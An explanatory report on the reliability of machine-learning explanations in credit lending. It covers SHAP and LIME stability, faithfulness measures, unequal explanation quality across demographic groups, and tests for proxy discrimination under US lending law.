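Conti and colleagues ran LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method called DiCE 50 times each on 50 cases from each of four datasets. SHAP generally had the most stable rankings. On the diabetes and customer churn data, its values were practically identical in every run. DiCE was often not much better than random scores. On the churn data, LIME's top six features formed a clearly separate group for about 60% of customers, but its top four did so for only about 30%, so a longer list of top features can be reliable when a shorter one is not.

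SHAP's near-perfect scores seem to conflict with the findings on explanation multiplicity. This is likely because Conti and colleagues kept the background dataset fixed between runs, since identical values would be hard to get otherwise, whereas Hwang and colleagues redrew it.

A lender can therefore make its explanations repeatable by fixing the background dataset and the random seed. This prevents contradictory letters, but the choice of sample is still arbitrary. With 100 past applicants, there is still a one-in-five chance that the lender picks a sample that puts postcode first, and every rerun will then repeat that result. A larger sample reduces this chance.

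### Retraining the model

Unlike rerunning the explanation method, retraining changes the model being explained. Suppose the lender adds monthly bank deposits as a fourth input, and on the lender's scale deposits equal income for almost everyone. Training with one seed might replace 2 × income with 1.2 × income + 0.8 × deposits, while another seed might give 0.8 × income + 1.2 × deposits. Both models give almost every applicant the same score as before. The refused applicant's income and deposits are both −0.5, so income contributes −0.6 and deposits −0.4 under the first model, while income contributes −0.4 and deposits −0.6 under the second.

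Postcode, still at −0.8, is now the first reason under both models. Income's original contribution of −1.0 is split between two features, and neither half is large enough to come first, even though income is no less important to the lender than before.

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 credit-card default models that differed only in their random seed. They used data on 30,000 accounts in Taiwan, with 79 features after splitting categories into yes/no indicators. The models performed almost equally well, with a 77.4% to 78.1% probability of giving a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked the features by the total size of their SHAP values over all accounts.

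The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. An indicator for an eight-month payment delay in April always came last. Features in the middle varied much more in rank. Whether the customer was using revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Third place also varied, with September's bill there in 56 models and September's payment in 29.

Stability among the lowest-ranked features means little. For example, only two of the 30,000 accounts had an eight-month delay in April, so a model could hardly use that feature. Such features also raise Kendall's W, a measure of overall agreement between rankings, which was 0.98 out of a possible 1. Lin and Wang warn lenders against relying on a highly ranked feature if its rank is unstable.

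Their ranking covers all accounts together, so it doesn't show how often one applicant's reasons would change. Caraker and colleagues argue that, under simplifying assumptions, explanations of individual cases are on average at least as unstable as overall rankings, because adding up many cases cancels some of the variation.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Could a better ranking method avoid the problem? Caraker and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it could not. They consider rankings based on each feature's overall importance in a model, such as the average size of its SHAP values, and define three properties:

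- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model.
- A ranking is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- A ranking is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, without ties.

(Faithfulness in this sense takes the attributions for granted. It doesn't require them to describe the model correctly.)

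The theorem applies when the models have the *Rashomon property*, meaning that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j has the larger attribution in at least one model and k has it in at least one other. No ranking can then be at once stable, complete and faithful to every model.

The proof uses two such features, j and k, and two models that disagree about which has the larger attribution. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say j. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for the model in which k has the larger attribution, so it is not faithful to that model. Putting k first causes the same conflict with the other model.

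The proof is written in Lean, a formal language, and a computer has checked every step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Some of the further results, including the estimates of how severe the problem is for different types of model, rely on additional axioms. Some of these axioms concern how often boosted trees (models that add up many small decision trees, each correcting the earlier ones) use each of several correlated features. Using Lean, Caraker and colleagues found and corrected two contradictions in the first version of the axioms. The check guarantees that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that a particular lender's data satisfy those assumptions.

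Caraker and colleagues derive the Rashomon property for features that are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them doesn't change how well a model can predict. The type of model must also have no built-in preference for either feature, and training must involve some randomness. Under these conditions, each order of the two features comes up half the time. Correlation alone doesn't ensure the property, although the paper's summary can give that impression.

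If one feature is more important on average, the less common order occurs in a share of models of roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Δ is the average gap between the two attributions, σ is the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of half a standard deviation gives 31%, and a gap of two gives 2%. In a set of 32,581 loans, for instance, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but retraining did not make their order unstable because age contributed three times as much.

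The theorem is also less surprising than its name. One list cannot match two models that use their inputs differently, and nobody should expect it to. A faithful explanation has to change when the model changes, just as it has to change when a slightly different input triggers different reasoning. The result matters in practice only if equally accurate models often differ in this way. (It has a corollary about audits for proxies, which depends on the same condition.)

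### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets and examined every pair of features with a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative. They counted a pair as unstable if its less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models, meaning at least three of the 20. Fifty-two datasets (68%) had at least one unstable pair. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

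The paper's introduction presents the 68% as the share of datasets in which the "most important feature" changes after retraining. But the survey counted any dataset with at least one unstable pair of features, even if both features were unimportant, so the figure does not show how often the most important feature changes.

Caraker and colleagues also describe 68% as a conservative lower bound, because using 20 models often misses a pair whose true rate is just above 10%. But a pair below 10% can also look unstable by chance, and datasets with more pairs have more chances for this error. By their figures, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of looking unstable. If pairs were independent, a dataset with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of being counted as unstable. They aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but the survey could still overstate the problem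 for datasets with many features.

In detailed tests on a breast cancer dataset, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, changed order in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. The attribution method was not the main cause of the instability, because 97% of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values worsens a model's predictions.

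Part of the instability, however, arose because each seed also changed which patients were in the test set. With a fixed test set, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. When the researchers switched off random sampling of rows and features during training, all 50 models gave the same ranking. Training on different subsets of patients then made some pairs unstable again.

The evidence on how much two features' effects must differ before their order is stable is contradictory. Two of the paper's simulations use features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects on the outcome that differ by 0.2, for example 1.1 and 0.9. Retraining reversed their order 48% of the time in one simulation and 0% in the other, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The first result implies that the order remains doubtful until one feature matters about twice as much as the other, while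 the second implies that a modest difference is enough.

Lenders should also be careful with the paper's example of a credit model in which SHAP names income as the main factor after about half of 20 retrainings and the debt-to-income ratio after the other half. The example is an illustration, not an experimental result. In the paper's simulated credit data, these two features had a correlation of 0.99 but changed order only 8% of the time.

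The results were more worrying in a separate simulation with 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains about 25 models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie when the difference between two features' averages is less than 1.96 standard errors. A tie means that the order couldn't be determined from these models, but it doesn't prove that the two features are equally important.

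Averaging works because random differences between models partly cancel out. To keep the chance of a wrong order down to 5%, the number of models has to be at least

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Twenty-five models are enough if the gap Δ is at least a third of σ. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, the gap is only about 0.15σ, so the formula requires about 120 models.

The results with 25 models are accordingly mixed. Reversals fell below 1% in one set of simulations and to between 3% and 4% in another. But two monthly bill amounts in the Taiwanese credit-card data still changed order 16% of the time, and the breast cancer pair 30% of the time. The paper reports no reversals for the breast cancer pair with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so the averages would have been identical if each used all of them.

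For the lender that added bank deposits, averaging gives income and deposits −0.5 each, so both rank below postcode at −0.8. The applicant would still not learn that income and deposits together contributed −1.0, more than postcode did. The lender therefore also needs to report the group's total, as Caraker and colleagues recommend for correlated features.

Another difficulty is that only one of the models was used to refuse the applicant. Suppose it was the one with weights of 1.2 for income and 0.8 for deposits. The applicant can't earn more but could raise deposits from −0.5 to 1.8 with help from relatives. Under the average of the two models, both weights are 1, so the score would rise by 2.3 to 0.1 and the applicant could expect approval. Under the actual model, the score would rise by only 0.8 × 2.3 = 1.84, to −0.36, and the applicant would be refused again. The two models agree about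 almost everyone, but they would now disagree about this applicant.

Caraker and colleagues accept that the average does not explain an individual model. They intend DASH to explain what models of that type tend to learn from the data, rather than what one model learned. For someone debugging the model in use, they recommend that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability. The same combination would suit the refused applicant, because the SHAP values of the model in use describe this decision and the average helps to show whether the order of the reasons depended on the random seed.

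A lender could also base its decisions on the average score of the 25 models, which would make the average of their SHAP values the right explanation. SHAP values are weighted sums of model outputs, so with a fixed reference, the average of the models' SHAP values for an applicant is exactly the SHAP value of their average score. This holds only if the values for that applicant are averaged with their signs kept, whereas DASH averages absolute values over many cases and leaves the model in use unchanged. Retraining all 25 models would usually change the scores and the reasons less than retraining a single model would, but the lender would have to run 25 models for every application.

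## Whether a stable explanation is also faithful

Suppose the lender replaces SHAP with a program that outputs "income" for every refused applicant. The output stays the same when an applicant's debt changes slightly and when the lender reruns the program or retrains the model, so the program gets a perfect result on every stability test described so far. It would also output "income" for a lender that based its decisions only on debt.

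The program happens to be right about the original applicant, because income is the first reason for that refusal, so checking a few cases might not expose it. A more revealing test is to change the model drastically and see whether the explanation changes too.

### Sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea in two tests of methods that explain image classifiers. In the *model parameter randomisation test*, the tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and compares the attributions before and after. In the *data randomisation test*, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network until it has memorised them. That network is more than 95% accurate on its training images but no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces similar attributions for this network and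 the properly trained one, those attributions can't reveal what the properly trained network learned about how images relate to labels.

We can run the first test on the loan formula by changing its weights from 2, −1 and 1 to, say, −0.3, −1.5 and 0.7. The refused applicant's SHAP values become 0.15 for income, −0.6 for debt and −0.56 for postcode. Debt is now the main reason and income counts slightly in the applicant's favour, but the program still outputs "income".

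Some widely used methods behaved much like that program. Adebayo and colleagues took a network that recognises objects in photographs and randomised the weights in its 17 blocks of layers, one block after another, starting at the output. The plain gradient, the slope of the network's score with respect to each pixel, changed as it should. So did Grad-CAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when no learned weights were left. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

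The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. This method averages the slopes between a reference image and the actual one, then multiplies them by the difference between the two images. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. With the signs ignored, the maps stayed similar, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. One reason is that a pixel equal to its reference value gets zero under any weights. (In the same way, an applicant with exactly average debt always gets a debt contribution of zero, so some similarity is harmless.)

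*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a more extreme case. After full randomisation, the most important tenth of the image regions in one kind of map overlapped with the original's by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The maps' cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure, but cosine similarity tends to be high for smooth maps without negative values, whatever they highlight.

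The result also depends on the network and the images. Adebayo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad changed substantially when they shuffled the labels. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the researchers randomised the final layer, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on those images because it highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. A lender therefore needs to run the check on its own model rather than rely on someone else's result for the same method.

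*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that computes SHAP values and then reverses every sign would pass the checks, because its output would change whenever the weights did, but that output would show a refused applicant's low income as having helped.

### Three measures, two explanations

Measures of faithfulness compare what an explanation implies with what the model does when its input changes. Three common measures can give conflicting results even for a very simple model.

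A hypothetical lender adds up penalty points and refuses anyone with 5 or more. A past default carries 6 points, a missed payment 5, and high debt 4. The lender applies only the larger penalty to someone with both a default and a missed payment, so an applicant with all three has 6 + 4 = 10 points.

Explanation A gives each fact the points it would produce on its own, which is 6 for the default, 5 for the missed payment and 4 for the debt. Explanation B gives each fact the points that would disappear without it. Removing the default lowers the total by only 1 point, because the penalty for the missed payment then applies. Removing the missed payment changes nothing, and removing the debt lowers the total by 4. So the main reason is the default in A and the debt in B.

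Let x be the application, with 1 for each fact that is present and 0 for each that is absent, and let s(x) be the number of points. *Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, tests whether the attributions φ predict how the score changes:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here I is a randomly chosen change to the input. The attributions predict that the score will drop by φᵀI, and the square brackets contain the actual drop.

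DeYoung and colleagues proposed the other two measures for explanations that name a set of features R as the reasons. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the score when only the named features remain, and *comprehensiveness* is the drop when someone removes them:

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A faithful explanation should have low infidelity, a low sufficiency score (despite the name) and high comprehensiveness. In the table, R is the main reason from each explanation, and infidelity is calculated by removing one fact at a time.

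| Measure | Better if | A (default) | B (debt) | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | low | (5² + 5² + 0²) ÷ 3 ≈ 16.7 | 0 | B |
| Sufficiency | low | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | A |
| Comprehensiveness | high | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 6 = 4 | B |

It would be a mistake to choose between the explanations by counting the measures each one wins. B wins on two, but debt has no influence on this decision. Without the debt, the applicant would still have 6 points and be refused. If both the default and the missed payment were clerical errors, the remaining 4 points would mean approval. B does well because the measures are based on points, whereas the applicant cares about the refusal. If s is instead 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, A has a perfect sufficiency score of 0 and B has the worst possible score of 1, while both score 0 for comprehensiveness.

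Which explanation has the better infidelity score can also depend on how many facts the tester removes at once. The SHAP values for this applicant are 3.5, 2.5 and 4. When the tester removes one fact at a time, B scores better, with an infidelity of 0 compared with about 4.2 for SHAP. When the tester removes all three at once, SHAP scores 0 and B scores 25, because SHAP predicts the drop of 10 exactly and B predicts a drop of only 5.

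### Incomplete specification or unreliable measures

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace conflicts between faithfulness measures to three choices that every measure they consider requires: which comparison inputs to use, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, and each rewritten measure ranks explanations in the same order as the original.

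In the points example, sufficiency compares the applicant with someone who has only the named problem, and a high score for that person supports the explanation. Comprehensiveness compares the applicant with someone who has every problem except the named one, and a low score supports the explanation. Infidelity uses whatever changes the tester picks and measures how accurately the explanation predicts their effects.

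How a measure combines its results also affects the score. *Faithfulness correlation* computes a correlation, while infidelity averages squared errors. Doubling every number in explanation B would leave its correlation with the actual drops at 1 but raise its infidelity from 0 to about 5.7.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures in the table can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example compares three lists of attributions for a model with four features and a score of 20. One list has the best infidelity (0, against 25.5 and 28), another has the best sufficiency (13, against 14 and 19), and the third has the best comprehensiveness (19, against 15 and 14). The model isn't erratic, since removing a feature never raises its score.

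They conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a bare list of reasons doesn't settle which claim it makes. "The default was the main reason" could mean that the default was enough to produce most of the points, which is true. It could also mean that the applicant would have had far fewer points without it, which is false. On this view, the use of the explanation has to determine which claim to test. (Shanklin and colleagues try this out on the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants.)

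Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four fidelity measures, including infidelity, on decision trees. They trained the trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images of simple shapes, one with black backgrounds and one with textured ones. A decision tree shows which pixels it used for a given image, so they could construct what they regarded as a perfect explanation and check whether each measure gave it a perfect score. None of the measures did, and the best was 30% away from the expected value. They concluded that current measures are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

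That experiment is less decisive than it sounds, because its "perfect" explanation depends on a choice about how to measure importance. The explanation lists the pixels on the tree's path to its answer and weights them by how well each split separated the data. But a tree can check a pixel and give nearly the same answer whatever the pixel's value. A measure based on changes in the output would then give that pixel little importance, and the path-based explanation would score badly even if the measure was working correctly. Infidelity also requires the weights to be in the same units as the output.

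Still, some unreliability is real. Blacking out part of a photograph, or combining one applicant's income with another's debt, can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, and a model's response to those may provide little evidence of how it treated the actual case. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues included textured backgrounds to study this problem. They also describe earlier work in which Tomsett and colleagues ran their own sanity checks on two faithfulness measures and judged both unreliable.

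Shanklin and colleagues accept that measures can be noisy but treat noise as a separate problem. The points example supports them, because every number in the table is exact and better measurement would not make the rankings agree. A tester with a complex model faces both problems, and has to decide what the explanation is supposed to mean before asking how precisely a measure checks it.

### Averages over groups of people

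A method can score well on average and still give poor explanations to some people. Suppose it identifies the main reason correctly for 95% of 900 applicants from one ethnic group and for 50% of 100 applicants from another. It is correct for 90.5% of all applicants, but half of the smaller group get the wrong reason.

Two studies in 2022 looked for such gaps in tables of data. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often a simple explanatory model gives the same output as the complex model it explains. They call this fidelity. Their main measure is the shortfall of the worst-served group,

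$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j)$$

where F is the fidelity for everyone and F_j the fidelity for group j.

They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets and explained both with LIME, SHAP, an additive model and a small decision tree. The additive model and the tree each imitated the whole trained model. With LIME, the worst-served group fell short of the average by the following percentage points.

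| Prediction (groups) | People | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (sex) | 48,842 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam (race) | 20,427 | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 21,139 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending (race) | 6,150 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Balagopalan and colleagues report that most of their gaps are significantly greater than zero. This adds little, because a gap defined this way can never be negative, and random differences between groups will usually make it positive. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. A shortfall of 21.4 points is hard to dismiss, but chance may have inflated it, since it is the largest of five racial groups' shortfalls in a test set of about 2,000 students.

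SHAP had no gaps in fidelity between groups when it used every feature. This is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful, because SHAP values always add up to the model's output, and fidelity in this sense measures only whether the output matches. A program that attributed each applicant's whole score to income, including the refused applicant's −2.2, would also have perfect fidelity for every group. With fewer features, SHAP had gaps too.

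Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, covered more aspects of explanation quality: faithfulness, stability, consistency between reruns, and the number of features with a substantial attribution. They applied six explanation methods to logistic regressions and neural networks on German credit data, student grades and COMPAS. They compared groups by sex in the first two datasets and by race in COMPAS, and repeated each experiment with five random splits of the data.

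Of 162 combinations, 30 (18.5%) had a statistically significant gap, where chance alone would produce about eight. The gaps were unevenly distributed:

| Aspect of quality | Significant gaps |
|---|---|
| Effect of altering features outside the top five | 11 of 36 |
| Overlap of the top five with the model's weights | 2 of 18 |
| Number of substantial features | 11 of 36 |
| Stability under small changes | 5 of 36 |
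| Consistency between reruns | 1 of 36 |

With only five splits, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, so even a gap that runs in the same direction in every split can only just reach significance. The other 132 combinations are therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures for language models. It applied six attribution methods to five models, the largest with about 355 million parameters. Two of the four datasets consisted of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he", and the task was to identify the gender. The task in the third was to decide whether a sentence expressed a stereotype, and the fourth was COMPAS rewritten as text. Seven measures covered faithfulness (including sufficiency and comprehensiveness), robustness to small changes, and complexity, meaning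 how many words an explanation spreads its attributions over.

Of 5,040 results, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female inputs, and 54.8% also had what the researchers call a considerable effect size. The results come from 1,008 set-ups, each run five times, with every run counted separately. The threshold for a considerable effect is modest, at a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow normal distributions, then at that threshold a random explanation for the favoured gender scores better than a random one for the other about 56% of the time.

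No method stands out as the fairest. Of the six methods Dai and colleagues tested, Integrated Gradients had the largest number of significant gaps, but Dhaini and colleagues found that it had the fewest considerable gaps.

### Where the gaps come from

How much LIME's fidelity differs between groups depends on the model. On the income data, the gap between men and women was 20.6 points for the neural network but only 2.4 for the logistic regression. LIME approximates the model with a weighted sum, which works for everyone if the model is itself close to a weighted sum. Otherwise, it works only for people around whom the model is nearly linear. If one group has more members near a bend or a threshold in the model, its explanations will be worse, even though LIME uses the same procedure for everyone.

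The gap also depends on the explainer. For the same kind of neural network on the same income data, it was 2.4 points with the additive model, 3.4 with the decision tree, and 20.6 with LIME.

Small group size does not fully explain the gaps. In the income data, the larger of the two groups had the worse explanations. The shortfall of 6.9 points is about a third of the gap of 20.6, so the worse-served group must have made up about two-thirds of the people. Gaps also remained when Balagopalan and colleagues trained the complex models on equal numbers from each group. Repeating members of smaller groups in the decision tree's training data did not reliably help, and in one case it made the gap considerably larger. Dhaini and colleagues found gaps even with 1,610 sentences for each gender. A small group can still make an explainer less accurate, and it always makes the measured gap less certain.

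When Balagopalan and colleagues trained a neural network on the bar exam data to give more equal predictions across races, the tree's average fidelity gap between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But on another fidelity measure, which compares how the tree and the network rank students, the gap was 5.8 points before and 7.0 after.

Dhaini and colleagues put more of the blame on the explanation methods. To exclude bias from earlier training, they trained two models from scratch on the matched sentence pairs, and more than 80% of the results still showed a significant gap. Unequal data therefore can't be the only cause, but the model could still be one. Suppose a model learns to answer "female" when it finds female words and "male" otherwise. Deleting "she" would then change the answer, but deleting "he" would not. An explanation that names the pronoun would score high on comprehensiveness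 for female sentences and zero for male ones, even though the explanation method did the same thing in both cases. The study's results fit this account, because the direction of the faithfulness gaps usually depended more on the model than on the explanation method.

The choice of measure can also create a gap between groups. For logistic regressions, Dai and colleagues counted how many of an explanation's top five features were among the five largest weights. The only two significant gaps on this measure came from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which report contributions rather than weights. As with the loan formula, even exact contributions can rank features differently from the weights, and this can happen more often in a group whose members differ from the reference in other ways. Gradient methods return the weights themselves and showed no gap. Before concluding that an explainer caused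 a gap, a tester should check whether exact attributions would produce the same one.

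## What makes a feature a proxy for a protected attribute

The lender that refused the applicant never asked about ethnicity, but it deducted 0.8 points for a postcode index that may differ on average between ethnic groups. Whether this counts as using ethnicity depends on the definition of a proxy. Researchers and courts use several definitions, and the same feature can be a proxy under one but not another.

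### Why the definition matters in law

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without a sufficient business reason, even if nobody intended the harm. Someone challenging the postcode index has to connect the postcode to ethnicity itself if they allege disparate treatment. If they allege disparate impact, they can start from unequal approval rates and don't need a definition of a proxy.

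That connection now matters much more for most loans. Since the 1970s, regulators had read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, as covering disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reversed this in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) reasons that the Act, unlike some other discrimination laws, has no wording about the effects of a lender's practices. Neutral criteria now violate the Act only to the extent that they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone has "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those characteristics.

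A purely statistical proxy is therefore not enough. Suppose a training program gave the postcode index its weight because the index predicted repayment in old data, and nobody at the lender had ethnicity in mind. The new wording seems to leave the applicant without a claim under the Act. The outcome is less clear if the lender discovers the link to ethnicity but keeps the index because it improves predictions. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but it declined, saying that courts are better placed to judge such evidence.

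Unequal effects can still be unlawful under other federal and state laws. The Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims. The main federal law on employment discrimination allows them too. Courts may also strike down the new rule. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy organisation, reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* that a pending lawsuit seeks to overturn it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading.

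### Features that carry information about a group

Under the broadest definition, a proxy is any feature that carries information about a protected attribute. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) use the term *proxy capacity* for how far someone could recreate the attribute from the feature. They distinguish *simple proxies*, which are single features, from *complex proxies*, which are sets of features that together reveal the attribute.

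We can compare the definitions on five cases: postcode, surname, length of credit history as a sign of age, credit score, and a pair of features that reveals a person's sex only in combination. As an example of such a pair, suppose that Hill School took only boys and Lake School only girls until 2000, when they switched, and that equal numbers of the lender's applicants left each school before and after the switch. Neither the school nor whether an applicant left before 2000 gives any information about the applicant's sex on its own, but together they determine it.

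Analysts often measure a feature's capacity to predict a protected attribute with a single number, such as a correlation or the *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the attribute. This number can be low even when some of the feature's values almost determine the attribute. Weerts and colleagues examined the Adult data, which come from the 1994 US census. The mutual information between sex and a person's relationship to the householder was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands were men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were women. The mutual information was low because other categories, such as living outside a family, contained many people of both sexes.

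### The distributional proxy test

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test that looks for the most revealing part of a feature instead of averaging over all of it. Sharma works for Upstart, a US company that runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

The *distributional proxy test* has three steps:

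1. Divide the feature's values into regions. Each surname can be a region of its own, while a numerical feature such as a credit score might have ten regions with equal numbers of people.
2. Calculate the protected group's share of the people in each region, and take the largest share.
3. Call the feature a proxy if that share reaches the threshold

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. B is the strength of evidence the tester demands, measured as how many times more likely group members are than other applicants to fall in the region. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the region belongs to the group are B times the odds for applicants in general. T is those odds expressed as a share.

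With B = 19, the threshold is 9.5 ÷ 10 = 0.95 for a group that makes up half of all applicants, and 0.57 ÷ 1.54, or about 0.37, for a group that makes up 3%. Sharma lets the threshold vary because a fixed one of 0.95 would require far stronger evidence for small groups. To reach 0.95, a region would need a B of about 614 for a group of 3%, but only 4.75 for a group of 80%.

The following table applies the test to the five cases, using invented figures from towns with different populations.

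| Feature | Group (share of applicants) | Where the group is most concentrated | B in that region | Threshold at B = 19 | Proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | an ethnic group (50%) | 90% of one neighbourhood | 9 | 95% | no |
| Surname | an ethnic minority (3%) | 40% of people with one surname | 22 | 37% | yes |
| Length of credit history | people over 60 (20%) | 90% of those with over 40 years | 36 | 83% | yes |
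| Credit score | an ethnic minority (3%) | 9% of the lowest tenth | 3.2 | 37% | no |
| School | men (50%) | 50% of either school | 1 | 95% | no |
| Leaving before or after 2000 | men (50%) | 50% of either period | 1 | 95% | no |

The test flags the surname because it changes the odds more than the postcode does. This may seem backwards, since someone who assumes that everyone in the neighbourhood belongs to the ethnic group will be right 90% of the time, while most people with the surname don't belong to the minority, so the best guess about any of them is still that they don't. Testing for a change in the odds makes sense if the worry is that a model might single out a small minority, but it doesn't measure how accurately someone could recreate the attribute.

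Whether a feature counts as a proxy depends heavily on the choice of B. Sharma uses 19 for illustration in one set of experiments and 3 in another. In Californian census data, people of "some other race alone" made up about 12% of the total but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. That just exceeds the 28% threshold for B = 3, so education counts as a proxy for this group. The credit score and the postcode in the table would also count as proxies at this value.

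Sharma suggests that lenders choose B by looking at features the industry already accepts, such as credit scores. A lender that does so will choose a B high enough for credit scores to pass. The test is then useful for comparing other features with credit scores, but it can't provide an independent reason for accepting credit scores.

The size of the regions also needs care. Suppose a group makes up half of 10,000 applicants, and the lender divides an unrelated feature into 1,000 regions of ten people. The chance that at least one region consists entirely of group members is about 62%. Ten regions of 1,000 people avoid this problem but can miss a small pocket of group members. If 50 of the 1,000 people in a region form a pocket made up entirely of group members, and the other 950 are evenly split, the group's share of the region is only 52.5%. Sharma recommends using the lower end of an uncertainty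 interval for each region's share and correcting for the number of regions.

The test finds some proxies that averages miss. In simulations with 10,000 people, 20% of them in the group, Sharma created a numerical feature with a range of values where group members were concentrated. In one of the stronger versions, the feature's correlation with group membership was 0.02, but the largest share of group members in any region averaged 0.86, above the threshold of 0.83.

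Lenders rarely know their applicants' ethnicity and usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in the estimates make regions look less distinctive. If the estimate is 0.9 for every group member and 0.1 for everyone else, a region with 95% group members appears to have 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but the correction assumes that the estimates are equally accurate in every region. Sharma acknowledges that this assumption fails for postcodes, because the estimates partly depend on where people live. It should also fail for surnames, because the estimates partly depend on those too. Unless the lender has better data, the test is therefore least reliable for postcode and surname, the two features in the table that most obviously suggest ethnicity.

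### Combinations of features

The school and the leaving year each pass the test, although together they reveal every applicant's sex. Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only simple proxies. To find complex ones, Weerts and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the protected attribute from a set of features. This model should be at least as flexible as the lender's, so that it can find the same patterns. A small decision tree that splits on the school and then the year would correctly predict every applicant's sex.

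Combinations also create a problem for Sharma's proposed remedy. The lender keeps a flagged feature but adds a correction, which a separate model calculates from the applicant's other features. In the simulations, every flagged feature passed the test after this correction. Highly predictive features kept between 68% and 90% of their contribution to accuracy.

But the lending model also receives the other features. In principle, a flexible enough model could learn to calculate the same correction and undo it to recover the original feature exactly. Each feature could then pass a proxy test on its own while the full set still revealed as much about the protected attribute as before.

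Prohibiting every set of features that can predict a protected attribute would not help. With enough inputs, almost any attribute becomes predictable, so such a rule would exclude most machine-learning models. It would also apply whether or not the model uses this information. If the lender reduced the weight on postcode to zero, the results in the table would stay the same.

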